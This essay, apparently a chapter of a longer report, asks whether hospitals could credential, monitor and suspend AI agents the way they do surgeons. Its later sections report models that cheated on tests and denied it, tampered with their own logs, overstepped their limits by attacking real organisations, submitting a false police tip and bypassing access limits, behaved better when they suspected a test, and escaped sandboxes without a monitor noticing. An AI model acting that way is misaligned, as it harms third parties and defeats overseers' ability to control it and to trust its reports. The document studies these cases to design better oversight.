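Granting privileges to a model, the trained network that a developer sells under a name such as Claude or Gemini, would leave out other things that affect an agent's behaviour, including its written instructions, its tools and settings such as how long it reasons before it answers. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes, none of them to the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort. A fault in another update kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, so it lost track of why it had taken previous steps. The third change, an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, lowered scores by 3% in one evaluation. Anthropic's own tests did not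 reproduce the problems at first.

A privilege granted to the model would have stayed valid throughout, so it makes more sense to grant it to a fixed version of the whole system. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for medicine. Hospitals would register each "clinical AI skill" on a card and treat any change to its model, instructions, knowledge base or rules as a new version. If two hospitals used the same model with different instructions and tools, the two systems would be separate applicants, much like two surgeons from the same medical school.

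A software agent cannot pay damages, so an organisation has to answer for it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a responsible person or company, and "thick" identity for telling AI agents apart. In their fictional example, a home assistant makes 17 copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents to speed up an internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose human-owned legal entities, run by AIs, in which every official action carries a digital certificate.

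A hospital probably does not have to decide whether it employs one agent or a thousand, as long as all copies of a version share one privilege and all lose it when the version fails. It does need a rule for delegation between agents. A surgeon cannot authorise a colleague to operate, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes limits on which permissions one agent may pass to another.

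Technical standards for this are still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how its permissions should change when it gains new tools. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments.

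Another option is to grant the privilege to the clinician who uses the software. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, suggests certifying clinicians to use particular AI tools, with training on each tool's known failures and on when to override it. This suits software that advises a surgeon, but not software that acts without a clinician looking at the individual case, because there would be no clinician to certify.

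### When does an update make a new applicant?

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one did correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these failures negative flips. They compared successive versions of small, openly available models on the same questions. In one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model. Each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% of them.

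Larger commercial models may be steadier. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined the effect of switching to a newer model in software that grades search results. With one set of instructions, the regression rate between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%. A different set produced much higher rates for nearly every family of models, which is another reason to assess the instructions along with the model. Even at a 2.3% regression rate, a prescribing agent could make 2,300 new mistakes in 100,000 renewals, and a higher average score would hide them.

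Chatbots' answers to medical questions also change over time. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 clinical scenarios to three chatbots and compared their answers between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. Software updates may not explain all the changes, since chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

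Requiring a full application after every correction would be impractical. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, which concerns AI-generated dietary advice, accepts a partial check only if the change is isolated and cannot affect clinical decisions. A change to the software's model, instructions, sources, autonomy or patient population means repeating the affected tests, and perhaps all of them. The hospital can also invalidate the old evidence without changing the software, and *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* gives the example of a laboratory that installs new analysers or changes its reference intervals, the ranges it treats as normal.

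A hospital could freeze the version it has tested. This is easier with an open model on its own computers than with a service the developer updates remotely, but it also delays improvements. When the hospital upgrades, it can rerun last year's cases on the new version overnight, which it can't do with a surgeon returning from a long absence. Doctors then need to review only the cases where the answer changed. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old version, but no single warning sign reliably identified those questions for every update.

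### Writing the privilege

A surgeon's privilege names a procedure and leaves much of the rest to her judgement, but a software agent's privilege has to specify more. An invented example might look like this.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | Version 4.2 of the renewal system, including its instructions, tools and drug database |
| Task | Renew amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, at the current dose for up to 90 days |
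| Population | Adults who are not pregnant and have had a blood pressure reading in the past six months |
| Setting | The hospital's outpatient clinics, where the system can read the full record |
| Autonomy | Sends renewals itself, and a doctor reviews a random 10% afterwards |
| Must refer | New symptoms, a recent fall or a missing record |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when any part of the system changes |

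Software can enforce most of these terms. In the design by Xu and colleagues, a separate control layer compares each proposed action with the card and blocks any that the card does not permit. Hospitals have no comparable barrier for surgeons who work outside their privileges. However, the control layer depends on accurate data, so if the record omits a pregnancy, it will allow the renewal.

Autonomy needs its own line because being able to do a task does not mean a system should do it alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates capability and permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue that goal without step-by-step supervision (level 4), but the company holds it at level 3, where people approve consequential actions,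 because a careless repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but it may only advise, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

The company gives as much weight to whether an action can be undone as it does to skill. A hospital could do the same, letting an agent book an appointment on its own but not cancel a transplant patient's drugs. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* also recommends setting a separate threshold for each task, based on the harm an error could cause.

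### Are bundles safe?

Core privileges rely on a surgeon's training in the whole specialty. Software has no comparable training, and it can fail at unexpected tasks. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, an updated Qwen model failed a school arithmetic problem about the fees for a week of classes, which the earlier version had solved.

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) go furthest in arguing against bundles, in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*. They define a competence by the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the professional role. Multiplying the number of categories in each (1,918 × 7 × 12 × 58 × 86) gives about 800 million combinations, and including the 84 ways for the AI to take part raises the total to more than 67 billion. They argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success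 in another. They do not measure this, and the claim is probably too strong, since it would make evidence from an outpatient clinic almost worthless on a ward.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* provides some indirect evidence by testing models on reports from several hospitals. For simple error detection and follow-up advice, the pattern of results was fairly stable across hospitals. For harder tasks, such as judging how suspicious a finding is, it depended more on each hospital's terminology and how complete its reports were. A hospital that had checked only the simple tasks could have been misled about the hard ones. But the study does not establish that software is more uneven than people. The Michigan studies of obesity surgery found that surgeons' skill does not always carry over either.

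There is a practical case for testing each item separately, however that comparison is settled. Hospitals bundle surgeons' privileges partly because few surgeons have enough recent cases of every operation. An agent can attempt hundreds of past cases for each drug on a list, so a hospital has little excuse for assuming that a system that renews aspirin safely will also renew an anticoagulant safely.

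When an agent combines tasks, the combined job needs its own tests and its own privilege, even if the agent has passed a test for each task. Xu and colleagues warn that two sound skills can be unsafe together if they assume different patients or time periods. Small error rates also add up. If an agent needs ten steps to finish a job and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole job right only about 90% of the time.

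### Benchmarks as credentials

A model's closest equivalent to a diploma is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The developer usually reports the score, as a surgeon reports her training. A hospital can confirm the surgeon's training with her residency director, but to confirm a model's score it would have to repeat the test or find someone independent who has.

The committee would also have to ask which edition of the test each developer used, because two products' scores might come from different editions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) concerns MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations whose creators have corrected and replaced items since its first release. When the researchers tried to reproduce the scores Anthropic had reported for its healthcare product, their results came much closer on the original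 edition than on a later one. This does not suggest anything improper, since many others still use the original.

The product's name may not identify the candidate either. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that performance varied between releases sold under the same name, including two versions of Claude 3.5 from 2024. Newer models still need testing, because although later models did better on average in the breast ultrasound study, models from the same period differed substantially.

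Tests on the hospital's own records are better evidence because they reflect its patients, abbreviations and gaps in documentation. If the hospital keeps those records private, the developer cannot have trained the system on the answers. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite an analysis in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance when others tested them on outside data. A small hospital may not have enough cases or anyone to analyse them, so it might have to share the work with similar hospitals.

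### Who decides when the developer supplies the evidence?

Robot manufacturers that choose and pay proctors have an interest in the result, and so does a developer that tests its own agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would submit a working agent and a written case that the agent acts with no more than a stated degree of independence. The third party would run private tests and issue a certificate for that model, with those instructions and tools, in that environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, perhaps by a shorter route for minor changes.

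Testers would first let the agent work alone. If it fell short of a set success rate, they would give it increasing help, starting with simple approvals, until it reached that rate. The help it needed would determine its level. This measures how much an agent relies on people, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without help may still do serious damage in the other 5%.

The proposal names government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and private companies as possible issuers. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient. A government institute would be more independent, but it would know little about a particular hospital. The hospital's own clinicians could add that knowledge and make a recommendation to the board, as they do for surgeons. Savings on staff might tempt the board, so it would help if the outside tester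 published its results.

Whoever sets the pass mark has much of the control over which agents qualify. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy, but leaves the numbers to the people who design the scheme. If the developer chooses these numbers, an independent examiner may only confirm that the agent has met an easy standard.

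### Silent trials and the first live cases

Xu and colleagues recommend a silent trial before any clinical use, in which the software works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The hospital would record what the system would have done, which safety checks would have stopped it and how often it disagreed with clinicians. Xu and colleagues have not run such a trial.

A silent trial, in which the agent's output is recorded but not used, can cover thousands of cases without affecting patients. A surgeon has no equivalent, since she cannot perform a real operation without affecting the patient. However, a silent trial cannot show the consequences of the agent's actions. If the agent would have asked a question that the doctor did not, the record contains no answer, and we can only guess what the agent would have done next. When the agent and a clinician disagree, the agent may be right,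 so someone must judge each disagreement. The results also apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way when its output is used.

Case-by-case approval comes next in most schemes. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills one of four levels:

- shadow, where the agent only drafts;
- assist, where a person approves each action beforehand;
- autonomous-sampled, where the agent acts and a person checks a sample;
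- full, where the agent acts freely and people audit the record later.

A sales agent might assess potential customers at the full level but only draft contract terms on the same call. The assist level is stricter than proctoring because someone must approve everything the agent produces before it is sent, whereas a surgeon's proctor may have no duty to step in.

Utah requires 250 reviews for each medication group, which is too few to rule out a low error rate. Even a low rate matters more as software handles more cases. This table applies the earlier upper-bound formula to longer error-free runs, and to software that then handles a million renewals.

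| Reviewed cases without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors in a million that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At one minute each, 30,000 reviews would take a doctor 500 hours. That is a lot for one clinic but not for a national system, where many clinics could share the work if they all used the same version of the software.

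Rare combinations are harder to catch. If the system mishandles a type of patient who makes up one in every 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals will include no such patient. A million renewals would include about 1,000. The same software fault would recur wherever that version runs, whereas a surgeon with a similar weakness harms only her own patients. Reviewers should therefore deliberately include unusual cases, but count them separately from the random sample, because the formula applies only to the latter.

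### When the reviewer stops looking

The calculation also holds only if the doctor notices every error. If she notices only half, 250 renewals with no noticed errors rule out only error rates above about 2.4%, so a million renewals could include about 24,000 errors. If she notices one in five, they could include about 60,000.

There are good reasons to expect automation bias. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, cite research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-written AI answers. Doctors may also be tempted to skip careful review, because verifying a document for which they remain responsible may take considerable time even when the document is good.

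There are fewer measurements of what reviewers do. Doctronic's reviewers in Utah were evidently still paying attention, but those were the first months of a closely watched pilot. At Anthropic, several human and automated code reviews missed the fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. Neither case shows how quickly a reviewer's attention declines over months of correct answers, which a hospital would need to know before relying on approvals.

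An agent can also seem to improve because its reviewers are paying less attention. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent on a given skill when people correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed limit. Any automated quality score must also support the promotion, and a person must authorise it. But corrections would also fall if a reviewer were losing interest. Read literally, the rule would also hold back an agent that never needed correcting, since its correction rate could not fall.

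Weber and Taneja recognise the first problem and recommend periodic checks with planted errors. If a doctor caught 12 of 20, the best estimate would be that she notices 60% of errors, and the upper bound after 250 clean renewals would rise from 1.2% to about 2%. Twenty is a small sample, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and the hospital has to make sure none reaches a patient.

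A hospital could instead ask doctors to review fewer cases. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest that cheap models sort the cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people see only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. This would save doctors' attention for the cases that need it most. However, people could miss a mistake that no model flags, so the hospital should still review a random sample of the cases they don't see.

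It also helps if the software reports a confidence level that matches its accuracy. Clinicians surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) rejected autonomous prescribing by systems that didn't do this. They would accept more liability when a system reported its uncertainty, but assigned more liability to organisations than to individuals when it acted without referring cases to a clinician. That seems fair, since a doctor who never sees a case cannot correct the software's mistakes.

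Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose aims conflicted with its user's might exploit an inattentive approver by gradually asking for riskier permissions. Each request would look much like the one before. A written privilege offers some protection because an approver could not extend its terms by clicking "yes".

### Which designs have been tested?

In most published designs, software earns autonomy one task at a time and can lose it. Xu and colleagues call autonomy "a bounded, revocable permission". Zabolotnii and colleagues would let a clinical system first raise alerts, then recommend actions for people to review, and finally take limited action itself in clearly defined cases.

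*Intelligent AI Delegation* would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes, reversible tasks if they had, for example, a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation score. In healthcare, permissions would vary with the risk. If skill transfers poorly between tasks, a reputation earned on other tasks is a weak basis for permission to do a new one, so standing permissions are safest where mistakes are easy to undo.

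Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes an agent's permission depend on whether the evidence that originally supported it still applies. A person sets the maximum authority, and the control system recalculates how much of it the agent may use whenever the agent or its surroundings change. For example, an agent that passed its tests in calm financial markets might need human approval for each trade during a crash, even though the agent itself had not changed. Any order it had already queued would need fresh authorisation before it went through. A surgeon's privileges, by contrast, do not normally change when the intensive care unit is full.

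| Design | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison, scored by another AI model |
| Shajari | Scripted scenarios with a simulated broker |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two systems in use at ExxonMobil, with no published results on errors or harm |
| Xu and colleagues | An architecture for nine osteoporosis skills, not yet a working set |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | A conceptual framework |
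| Feng and colleagues | A proposal for certificates |

Weber and Taneja's experiment measured the quality of answers, not whether their promotion rule works. Their system's average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after it learned a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The scores predate any human review, and the pilot included no test of statistical significance. Shajari's tests checked that the software blocked out-of-date orders as designed. A revocable permission requires this, but the tests don't show that the permission should have been granted in the first place.

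None of these tests compared agents that earned autonomy in stages with agents that received it at once. A company with many similar offices could do so by randomly assigning each office to one approach and having reviewers who did not know the assignments count serious errors. This would be easier than a trial of proctoring for surgeons, because the offices could all start with identical copies of the agent.

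## Could software agents be monitored and suspended as practitioners are?

A hospital that lets an agent act alone must still check its work and be ready to stop it, as it would with a surgeon. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides this job into auditing a system before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Hospitals do roughly the same with FPPE, OPPE and peer review. An agent is easier to monitor than a surgeon in that it leaves a record of thousands of cases. But every copy of an agent has the same faults, and recent models often identify a situation as a possible test.

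### Counting errors

A surgeon who does 50 operations a year has too few deaths for her hospital to notice quickly that her results have worsened. A prescribing agent could handle 10,000 renewals in a few weeks. If its rate of serious errors doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the hospital could expect 20 errors in those renewals instead of 10. If 16 errors triggered a review, the hospital would have about an 84% chance of catching the change, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing had changed.

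These odds depend on someone recognising and counting every error. They get worse if doctors miss half the errors or review only a tenth of the renewals, even if the hospital lowers the trigger to compensate.

| What doctors review | Errors counted at 0.1% | Errors counted at 0.2% | Trigger | False alarm | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, noticing every error | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
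| All 10,000, noticing half the errors | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| A random 1,000, noticing every error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |

In the last row, the hospital is no better off than with the surgeon's 50 operations. It could match the first row's odds by reviewing a tenth of 100,000 renewals, but by then the agent would have made about 200 errors instead of 20. In the second row, a hospital that didn't know its doctors were missing errors might leave the trigger at 16, and would then have only about a 5% chance of detection.

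The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has reported bleeding is clearly an error, but doctors might disagree about renewing a blood pressure drug for someone who skipped her last appointment. Some errors are discovered only when the patient goes to another hospital.

Software can help find errors but misses some. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. AISI refined the monitor several times and checked it against known examples, but still treats the counts as minimums. Asking the agent is no substitute for monitoring, since Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

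### Searching the logs

In the design by Xu and colleagues, the system logs the software version, the output, any safety check that intervened and what the clinician did, and nobody can alter an entry afterwards. If clinicians repeatedly override the software or its performance drifts, the log can trigger a restriction, a suspension or a new round of validation. Such a log is better evidence than a surgeon's chart, which the surgeon largely writes, but only if the agent cannot write to its own log. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings.

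A complete log is of little use if reviewers can't find the relevant entries. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

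No hospital could re-examine every operation of the past year like this. But the evidence of the January incident had been on file for about seven months before anyone noticed it, so a hospital should not assume an agent is safe because it keeps good logs.

### One fault in every copy

Clinics that use the same version of an agent share its faults. The detection odds above assume that errors occur independently, but a shared fault may cause no errors for months and then hundreds in a day, for example when a pharmacy changes the format of its records. A monthly count would detect the fault, but too late to protect the patients affected by those errors.

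Identical copies also have advantages. The developer can correct all of them at once, and it can test an update in a few clinics by comparing them with clinics that keep the old version. A hospital has no such ready comparison group when it wants to know whether a surgeon's new technique is worse.

Switching to another company's agent may not remove the fault. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used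 fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. A hospital that suspends an agent for a fault should therefore test its backup agent for the same fault.

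### Agents that recognise a test

Doctors inspect the bowel more carefully when they know a camera is recording them, and some AI models also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. A judge model linked those signs to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by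 how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did find an effect, using a task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and in 34% of runs without that sentence. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 53% and 57%. The experiment used a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

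If a prescribing agent behaved like this, a proctor who saw it take 7 improper shortcuts in 100 cases could expect 34 in 100 unobserved cases. Reviewing more supervised cases would not help, because a supervised record is evidence about unsupervised work only if the agent behaves the same way in both.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A hospital could follow that advice and also give less weight to good behaviour under supervision, though it is unclear how much less. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better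 training or because the models recognised the test.

Hospitals can limit the problem by using evidence from ordinary work. In a silent trial, the agent receives real cases with nothing to mark them as a test. Once it acts alone, doctors can review a random sample of its completed cases. The hospital could also run the same cases with and without a sentence announcing a test, and compare the results.

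### What a monitor can see

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so a second AI system can read it and step in before they act. A proctor has no such access to a surgeon's thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

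One reason is that models now need to write less down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Mathematics is a poor guide to medicine, but a routine prescription renewal is short, and a capable model might complete it without writing anything a monitor could check. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less when they knew a monitor was watching.

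AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. It told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what software can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor detected almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct takes long reasoning or is hard to hide.

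### Waymo's limited privilege

Regulators already limit what some autonomous software may do without banning it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives permits for self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and finally deploys the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep testing with safety drivers, much as a hospital might put a surgeon back under a proctor.

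On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

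The state had a handful of alarming incidents as evidence, and Waymo had its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Both sides could be right. Construction closures on freeways must account for very few of those miles, so Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle closures badly. Hospitals grant separate privileges for the same reason, since a surgeon with excellent average results may still be unsafe at one operation.

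California also acted before anyone was injured, as a hospital does when it restricts a surgeon whose technique alarms a proctor even though her patients have recovered. But some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's freeway driving is otherwise as safe as its average, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. To find out, the state would need crash rates for freeways alone.

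Waymo's nationwide pause made sense because the same software drives its cars in every state. Hospitals that share an agent would also need to hear quickly when one of them restricts it. A company does not always have a correction ready for every copy. Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

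### Unintended actions on real websites

Some agents have already done the equivalent of working outside their privileges. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for access to some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

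The company did not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of them. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

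Anthropic told the police about the incident on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The delay was actually 81 days.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. A hospital could easily miss this in routine performance data. If it measured only completed tasks, it would rate such an agent highly, because an agent that gets past every obstacle completes more of them. A surgeon who operates without permission also improves her figures if the operation goes well. With software, the hospital can prevent some of this by letting the agent fill in forms while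 a separate program blocks it from submitting them.

### Suspension, and who does the work

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This was more like limiting a surgeon's privileges than suspending the surgeon, because Claude could keep working without the web.

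Software can also suspend an agent faster than any department chief could suspend a surgeon. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. People can act quickly too. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its search of the transcripts first turned up possible internet access.

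A hospital can reasonably suspend an agent on weaker evidence than it would need for a surgeon, since the agent loses no income and suffers no embarrassment. It should still set conditions for the agent's return. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. It had met these conditions by 1 October and could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

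These conditions concerned the test environment and the staff. A suspended surgeon usually has to show that she has improved, but a hospital may be able to make an agent safe by taking away one of its tools. If the developer retrains the agent instead, the new version needs new evidence.

The bigger difficulty is who does the work during a suspension. Colleagues can usually take over a suspended surgeon's patients, but suspending an agent stops every copy of it. If an agent renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and a clinician needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take more than 8,000 hours a year, or four or five full-time clinicians. A hospital that no longer employs those clinicians might keep a faulty agent running because its patients would otherwise run out of medication. Redding Medical Center had also come to depend on heart doctors it should have stopped, though it depended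 on them for revenue.

Hospitals should therefore decide on a fallback before they grant the privilege. They could go back to an earlier version of the agent, have doctors approve each case, or restrict the agent to its safest drugs. Xu and colleagues want every registered clinical skill to specify what happens when it fails. A hospital could also rehearse a suspension for a day each year to check whether its staff can still do the work without the agent.

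### Would a register of incidents work?

A shared register of incidents and restrictions would help hospitals choose an agent, but it could easily suffer from the same underreporting as the NPDB, to which nearly half of hospitals have never reported anyone. Developers have a similar reason not to report, because a report could lose them customers and mainly helps other people. Anthropic's disclosures show that some companies will report anyway, at least when the harm is small, but not how many incidents other companies have kept to themselves.

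Some hospitals keep suspensions under 31 days to avoid reporting them to the NPDB, and software developers might also look for ways to avoid a report. A developer could replace a faulty version with an "update" before anyone formally suspends it, leaving the bad record attached to a product that no longer exists. A useful register would have to treat such a withdrawal as reportable, as the NPDB does when a practitioner resigns during an investigation. It would also have to link each incident to the developer, the exact version and the organisation using it.

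Regulators could check reports about software more easily than reports about surgeons, because there are few leading developers and their logs should record what happened. An auditor could search a sample of the logs and compare the findings with the register. Penalties would probably help too, as they seem to with hospitals. Victims are an unreliable source because they may not know about an incident. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them.

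It is less clear how open a register should be. Federal law keeps NPDB reports on named doctors from the public, partly to protect individuals, and that reason does not apply to software. But Anthropic withheld names and details in October partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. A register could publish the product, version and type of failure immediately, and hold back technical details until the affected organisation has fixed the problem. Near misses might be reported through a separate confidential channel, since radiologists reported more errors once nobody was scoring them.

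### Who counts as a peer?

Surgeons can review another surgeon's work as peers, but an agent has no equivalent peer. A doctor can judge whether a prescription renewal was right but may not be able to tell from the logs why the agent approved it. An engineer could work that out but may not notice that the dose was wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. A review panel would need both. Another AI system could review far more cases, but it may have the same faults it is meant to detect, and if it came from the same developer, there would also be a conflict of interest.

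Outside evaluation is the closest thing to external peer review. METR (2026), for example, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR was not paid, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a small number of tests itself. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, whereas a hospital would not let a surgeon edit her proctor's report. METR disclosed all these arrangements.

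Outside review of AI models is also optional, whereas a surgeon at an accredited hospital cannot decline her initial evaluation. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

The review of the July incident was better. AISI and Anthropic investigated it separately and published their reports on the same day. Both had something to protect, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had given it internet access, but readers could compare the two accounts and see where they disagreed. Hospitals could require the same after a serious incident, with a third reviewer if the two reports disagree about the cause. Engineers from a rival developer would have the expertise to be that reviewer, but they would also have the same conflict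 of interest as the clinic's doctors in Astoria.

### Does a developer need a hearing?

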